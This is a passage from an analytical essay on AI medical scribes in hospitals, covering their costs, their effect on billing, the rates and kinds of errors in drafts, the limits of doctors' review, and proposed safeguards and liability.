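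There is little evidence that scribes meet even that low standard. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians' intention to leave hardly changed even though they reported much less burnout. Wachter says UCSF might lose a fair number of doctors if it turned the scribe off. He is probably right, but they would presumably go to hospitals that offered one. Murray told Axios that health systems would be forced to deploy scribes for this reason. Once they all have, no hospital gains an advantage in recruiting, and the remaining benefit comes from keeping doctors who would otherwise have cut their hours or left medicine. The malpractice claim is just as uncertain, because a fuller note could help a doctor in court but an uncorrected error in it could hurt the doctor's case.

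Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026) repeated Wachter's argument in July, alongside a framework by two emergency physicians, Andrew Taylor and Arwen Declan. They want hospitals to judge AI by its effects on patient care, staff, operations, education and finances, and to consider postponing a purchase if the hospital cannot define what it will measure. This would be a useful check on Wachter's approach, since a hospital could use "joy in practice" to justify almost any price. But Taylor and Declan do not yet have validated measures or a way to weigh one goal against another.

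Hospitals can recover the cost of scribes sooner by having doctors see more patients in the time saved. Wachter warns against turning five saved minutes into "five more minutes on the hamster wheel", because scribes were partly meant to make doctors and patients happier. Raising every doctor's targets would also burden those who write notes faster, who saved little time in the Adler-Milstein study.

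Health systems may still be tempted to add patients. Campbell called scribes "absolutely now essential" for handling Kaiser's volume of patients, and Wachter told Tradeoffs that a system like his might add one patient to his schedule every day, about six times the increase at UCSF. Following his warning would also have a drawback. He says that finding a primary care doctor in San Francisco is nearly impossible, and more visits would help the people who are looking.

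### Who pays for the fuller bill

Paige Nong and Neprash objected in JAMA Health Forum in January 2026 that somebody else is charged for the RVUs that help a hospital pay for its scribe. Neprash told NIHCM that many vendors advertise their scribes as a way to bill more intensively, and that a scribe might turn a preventive visit into a visit about a problem. The patient may learn of the change only from an unexpectedly high bill.

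According to UCSF, adopters' visits rose by 2.8% and their RVUs by 5.8%, so roughly half of the gain in RVUs came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each visit. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether doctors were providing more services, recording them more accurately or upcoding, which means billing for more than the visit justified. The rate of denied claims held steady, but that doesn't rule out upcoding, because an insurer can pay an inflated claim without noticing.

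The increase was larger at Riverside Health in Virginia, where RVUs rose by 11% after it began using Abridge. Charles Frazier, a senior executive there, gave an innocent explanation in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*. He said that doctors who write their notes hours later forget to mention, for example, that they discussed a patient's chronic lung disease, so they bill for a simpler visit than the one they conducted. This is plausible, but vendors are also interested in revenue. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) points out that Ambience, whose scribe UCSF chose, said publicly in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

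Broader billing data are harder to interpret. HLTH (2026) describes a Trilliant Health analysis that found a shift toward more expensive visit codes at all six health systems it examined. But the data run from 2018 to 2024, and generative AI scribes arrived only near the end of that period.

Wachter concedes most of the objection. He told KFF that health care costs seem to be rising as organisations adopt AI, because "we're all using it to create a better bill", and he included physicians and academic hospitals like his own. He told Tradeoffs that a hospital whose doctors save a few minutes will probably keep the money, since its margins are slim, and that the patient's bill won't obviously fall. He blames the way America pays for health care and does not expect AI to fix it. This fits his view that insurers and other outsiders did more harm to the EHR than the software did. But the concession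 weakens his financial case for scribes, because if a scribe pays for itself partly through fuller billing, that money comes from patients, employers and taxpayers. Unless the fuller record leads to better treatment, they mainly get a more attentive doctor in return.

Price is a more immediate problem for small practices. Melissa Lucarelli, a family physician in rural Wisconsin, told a panel that a scribe linked to her EHR would cost about $500 a month for each of her practice's three clinicians. She decided to wait and hopes that a scribe will eventually come with the EHR. Wachter's remarks to Medical Economics suggest that she may be right. He said that scribes had become a commodity within two years, that prices had begun to fall and that Epic, which makes UCSF's EHR, was now going to offer its own. Epic announced its product in February 2026. Doximity, an online network for doctors, already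 offers a free scribe, but users have to transfer the notes into the EHR themselves.

Waiting to adopt a scribe could still be expensive. Since October 2025 the insurer Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for complex visits by one billing level unless the documentation clearly supports them. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond to fuller billing by lowering their basic rates as well. A practice without a scribe would then take the cut without having had the extra income.

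## Errors in the draft and the limits of the doctor's review

Wachter accepts that AI scribes make mistakes, but he told Medical Economics that these are "usually not catastrophic", because the doctor reads the draft and, "at least in theory", corrects it. Yet he has argued since 2024 that doctors are bad at this kind of checking. If he is right about that, notes are a safe place to start using AI only if most errors would do little harm even when nobody caught them.

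### What goes wrong in a draft

Some errors are hallucinations. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* gives a typical example, a note that says the doctor plans to refer the patient to a neurologist when the doctor may never have said so. Gefen (2026) describes a stranger error in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, in which a patient who had agreed to AI transcription later found that a medical letter listed drug use she had never engaged in.

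Omissions can matter just as much. In one draft at the University of California, Davis, the scribe left out the patient's remarks about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Weight loss and fatigue can be early signs of cancer. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) list this omission among the more dangerous errors they collected in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

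A scribe can also misrecord something that was actually said. At Davis, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. That error is obvious, but a hurried reader might well have missed another one they caught, the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the cardiology note of a patient who had talked about past cancer treatment.

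Some errors in the draft start in the conversation itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that in simulated visits with a human interpreter, two scribes carried 55% and 60% of the interpreters' errors into the note. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of correcting these errors.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A false statement is on the page for the doctor to recognise, but to notice an omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing, perhaps after seeing several more patients. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* about their own results, in which omissions were by far the most common error.

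### How often drafts are wrong

Biro and Handley's team had medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts, adapted from real visits, to two commercial scribes. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, about three per note, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. Omissions made up 69% of the errors. This was a small simulation with scripted speech, and vendors have had nearly two years since its publication to improve their scribes.

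More recent figures are lower but hardly reassuring. For the census *One note in three*, researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. According to a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The share drops to 24.8% without invented identity details and dates, which a patient's existing record would normally supply. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. The lead author works for Composo, an AI-evaluation company that may gain from showing that scribes need testing, but the census also probably undercounts omissions, according to the paper.

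Taylor and colleagues published their results in April 2026, although the notes date from the summer of 2024. They asked 31 volunteer physicians to rate drafts from their own visits. Of the 356 drafts, 18% had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination and 9.3% something the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. About two thirds had no problems. The physicians typically rated the drafts about four hours after the visit and relied on memory, so they probably missed some omissions.

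In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of their documentation.

Kaiser Permanente, which provides scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, sounds as if it has had a much better experience. Daniel Yang, its vice president of AI, told KFF Health News that hallucinations are "quite rare" there, but he gave no rate. Errors that are rare per sentence can still affect many notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors fall at random, about one note in four would contain a hallucination at that rate. The figure is an average across 18 experimental set-ups, some of them presumably worse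 than a finished product, and Pimenta works for the scribe vendor Tortus.

Wachter says hallucinations have become far less common, and he is probably right. In his best example, which he gave Smith in 2024, UCSF's Sara Murray asked GPT-3.5 to write to an insurer requesting a blood thinner for a patient with insomnia, which makes no medical sense. The model produced a well-written letter that claimed growing support in the literature, and Murray searched the literature in case she had missed something. Six months later, GPT-4 refused the same request. But this example is about chatbots, and a model that invents fewer facts may still leave out what a patient said. Wachter talks much more about hallucinations than about omissions, which are the more common error in scribes' drafts.

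The evidence supports his claim that errors are usually not catastrophic fairly well. The Davis physicians rated 84% of the errors they found as mild to moderate. But they judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor had never given. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day on average. The ratings are subjective and describe possible harm, and a later clinician or the patient might still catch the mistake. Even so, the safety of scribes depends heavily on the doctor's review.

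### The fiftieth note

In a 2024 JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Wachter, Julia Adler-Milstein and Donald Redelmeier argue that watchful doctors are not a reliable defence against AI errors and suggest designing systems that help them. Shortly before it was published, Wachter explained to Smith that nobody would use an AI that was right half the time or need to check one that was always right. For the foreseeable future, he expected medical AI to be right 85 to 95% of the time, which is often enough for doctors to trust it but not often enough for them to stop checking it.

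People are poor at watching for rare mistakes. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, calls the gradual loss of attention a "vigilance decrement" and notes that it is worst with highly reliable systems. Because of automation bias, even a doctor who notices something odd may assume that the computer is right, as the staff did in the overdose case in *The Digital Doctor*.

Wachter put the argument more simply to Medical Economics in 2026. He described a doctor who has carefully reviewed 49 notes and found them all perfect, and asked whether that doctor will be fully attentive to the fiftieth. "If I am human, the answer is no," he said.

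In 2024 Wachter also warned that doctors would lose the skill they need to spot the AI's errors. He still worries about this in diagnosis but no longer in notes, because he can't imagine losing the ability to tell whether a note is accurate. He says doctors won't forget how to proofread, but they may stop doing it thoughtfully. This seems right for errors on the page, but finding an omission also takes memory of the visit, which may be weaker when the doctor hasn't written the note.

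### How many errors doctors catch

The most worrying evidence comes from patient messages. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar Health's centre for human factors research and co-wrote the two-product simulation, described simulations in which physicians answered patient messages with the help of an AI draft that contained an error, and 75% of them missed it. Reviewing a note may be easier, since the doctor heard the conversation. But an omission, unlike the error in a simulated message, isn't visible in the draft.

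Other evidence is more favourable. *For the record*, a review article, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is a simpler technology, though, and its errors are often easy to recognise. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from an AI draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five removed the invented details, and the one who left them in was the least experienced. This fits the worry about trainees, but it was a single error.

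Taylor and colleagues also measured how much physicians changed the drafts. The physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. They may have left some notes alone because the notes were fine, rather than out of carelessness, since two thirds of the drafts they rated had nothing wrong with them.

### When a better scribe makes things worse

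Wachter's argument implies that a more accurate scribe could lead to less accurate records, because doctors would check it less. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drafts contain 20 serious errors and doctors catch 90% of them, so 2 get into the record. A better scribe makes only 5 errors, but doctors trust it and catch just 40%, so 3 get through and patients are worse off. If doctors still caught 70%, an average of 1.5 would get through and patients would be better off.

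The better scribe makes a quarter as many errors, so its advantage would disappear if the share of errors doctors catch fell from 90% to 60%, because the share they miss would quadruple from 10% to 40%. Less careful review can cancel the gain only if doctors were good at checking in the first place. If they caught only a quarter of the errors, as in Ratwani's simulation, the old scribe would leave 15 of its 20 errors in the record. The better one would leave no more than 5, even if nobody read its notes.

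Experiments on visual search give some idea of how far attention falls. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wachter is right that people overlook a larger share when there is less to find, but the number of tools missed per hundred pictures still fell from 3.5 to 0.3, because far fewer pictures contained one.

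Wolfe's experiment took place in a laboratory session, not over months of reading notes, and it didn't involve automation bias. Still, it suggests that a much better scribe will usually mean fewer errors in the record, even if reviewers are less attentive. Lapses in attention by the fiftieth note are a good reason not to rely on review, but they don't justify choosing a worse scribe. To find out what happens with notes, a hospital could measure how many errors its doctors catch in their first month with a scribe and again a year later.

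### Possible safeguards

UCSF has no technical way to ensure that a doctor has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics. It could require the doctor to scroll to the end, but that would prove only that the text had been on the screen. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how many notes doctors leave unedited, since a rise could mean that doctors are paying less attention. It could also mean that the drafts have improved, so someone would still have to check a sample of the notes.

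Wachter suggested to Medical Economics that the scribe could mark a note green when its confidence is very high and yellow when it misheard a word or found a conflict. He didn't think anybody had really tested this. The colours would direct a tired doctor to the yellow notes, but they might also lead the doctor to skip the green ones. They would work only if the software could detect its own errors, and a scribe that has dropped a symptom as irrelevant may still mark the note green.

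Wachter also suggests planting errors in the drafts, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. He told Medical Economics that conversations about this were beginning. Airports already use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into a luggage scan. Before a note entered the record, a clinic's software would have to remove any planted error the doctor had missed. This seems the most promising of his suggestions, because the hospital could also measure how many errors its doctors catch.

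Wachter told KFF that "AI monitoring AI" is probably the only way to oversee the hundreds of tools a hospital will use. He chaired UCSF's patient safety committee for years and says it seldom checked a year later whether a fix still worked. Researchers have tried using AI to check scribes' notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI models did little better than chance at spotting omissions, the most common error. An AI checker may therefore be most useful for the errors that doctors can already see. The paper also examines ways to recover the ability to spot omissions, so later checkers may do better.

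Developers can also try to prevent omissions before the doctor sees the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) takes this approach and uses completeness as its main measure of success, partly because a doctor who has to search for missing facts loses some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

### Doctors make mistakes too

Wachter usually answers complaints about AI by asking how good the alternative is, and doctors' own notes are far from perfect. In the study of emergency discharge notes, researchers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, then checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the items probably mattered little. They checked only for items the AI had missed, so the comparison doesn't show whose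 notes were more complete overall.

Kevin Johnson, a paediatrician who leads applied informatics at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, told KFF Health News that studies generally find AI scribes' notes at least as good as traditional ones. The fair comparison is between a signed note that began as an AI draft and one that a doctor wrote, possibly late at night.

Doctors and AI scribes may still make different kinds of errors. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) write that a doctor's attention may lapse, while a scribe never tires but may confidently invent a symptom. They add that burnout also causes errors, so a scribe that relieves it might prevent some. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's AI oversight programme, said at the event where Ratwani spoke that an AI system can repeat one fault across many patients before anyone notices. Two methods with the same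 error rate can therefore carry different risks, and Coiera and Fraile-Navarro want studies that compare what happens to patients.

### Who answers for the signed note

In American practice, the doctor is responsible for the accuracy of the note. Texas requires clinicians to verify AI-generated documentation, and Medicare requires accurate records. Medical Economics reports that most scribe contracts disclaim much of the vendor's liability and require the physician to approve everything. Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer, told the publication that doctors also personally attest to every billing code, including any the AI recommended.

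Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that build AI to doctors, who are already short of time. Regulators do little to return that responsibility to the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use in England is regulated as a medical device.

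Wachter is relaxed about liability in the long run. He told Smith that if AI takes over a task completely, patients will sue the hospital or the technology company instead of the doctor, and malpractice law will "kind of sort itself out". That is less likely to help with scribes, because patients can still sue the doctor as long as a doctor signs the note. Ratwani wants vendors to share the responsibility. They control the software, and if they had to pay for some of its errors, they would have more reason to build and test the safeguards Wachter is asking for.
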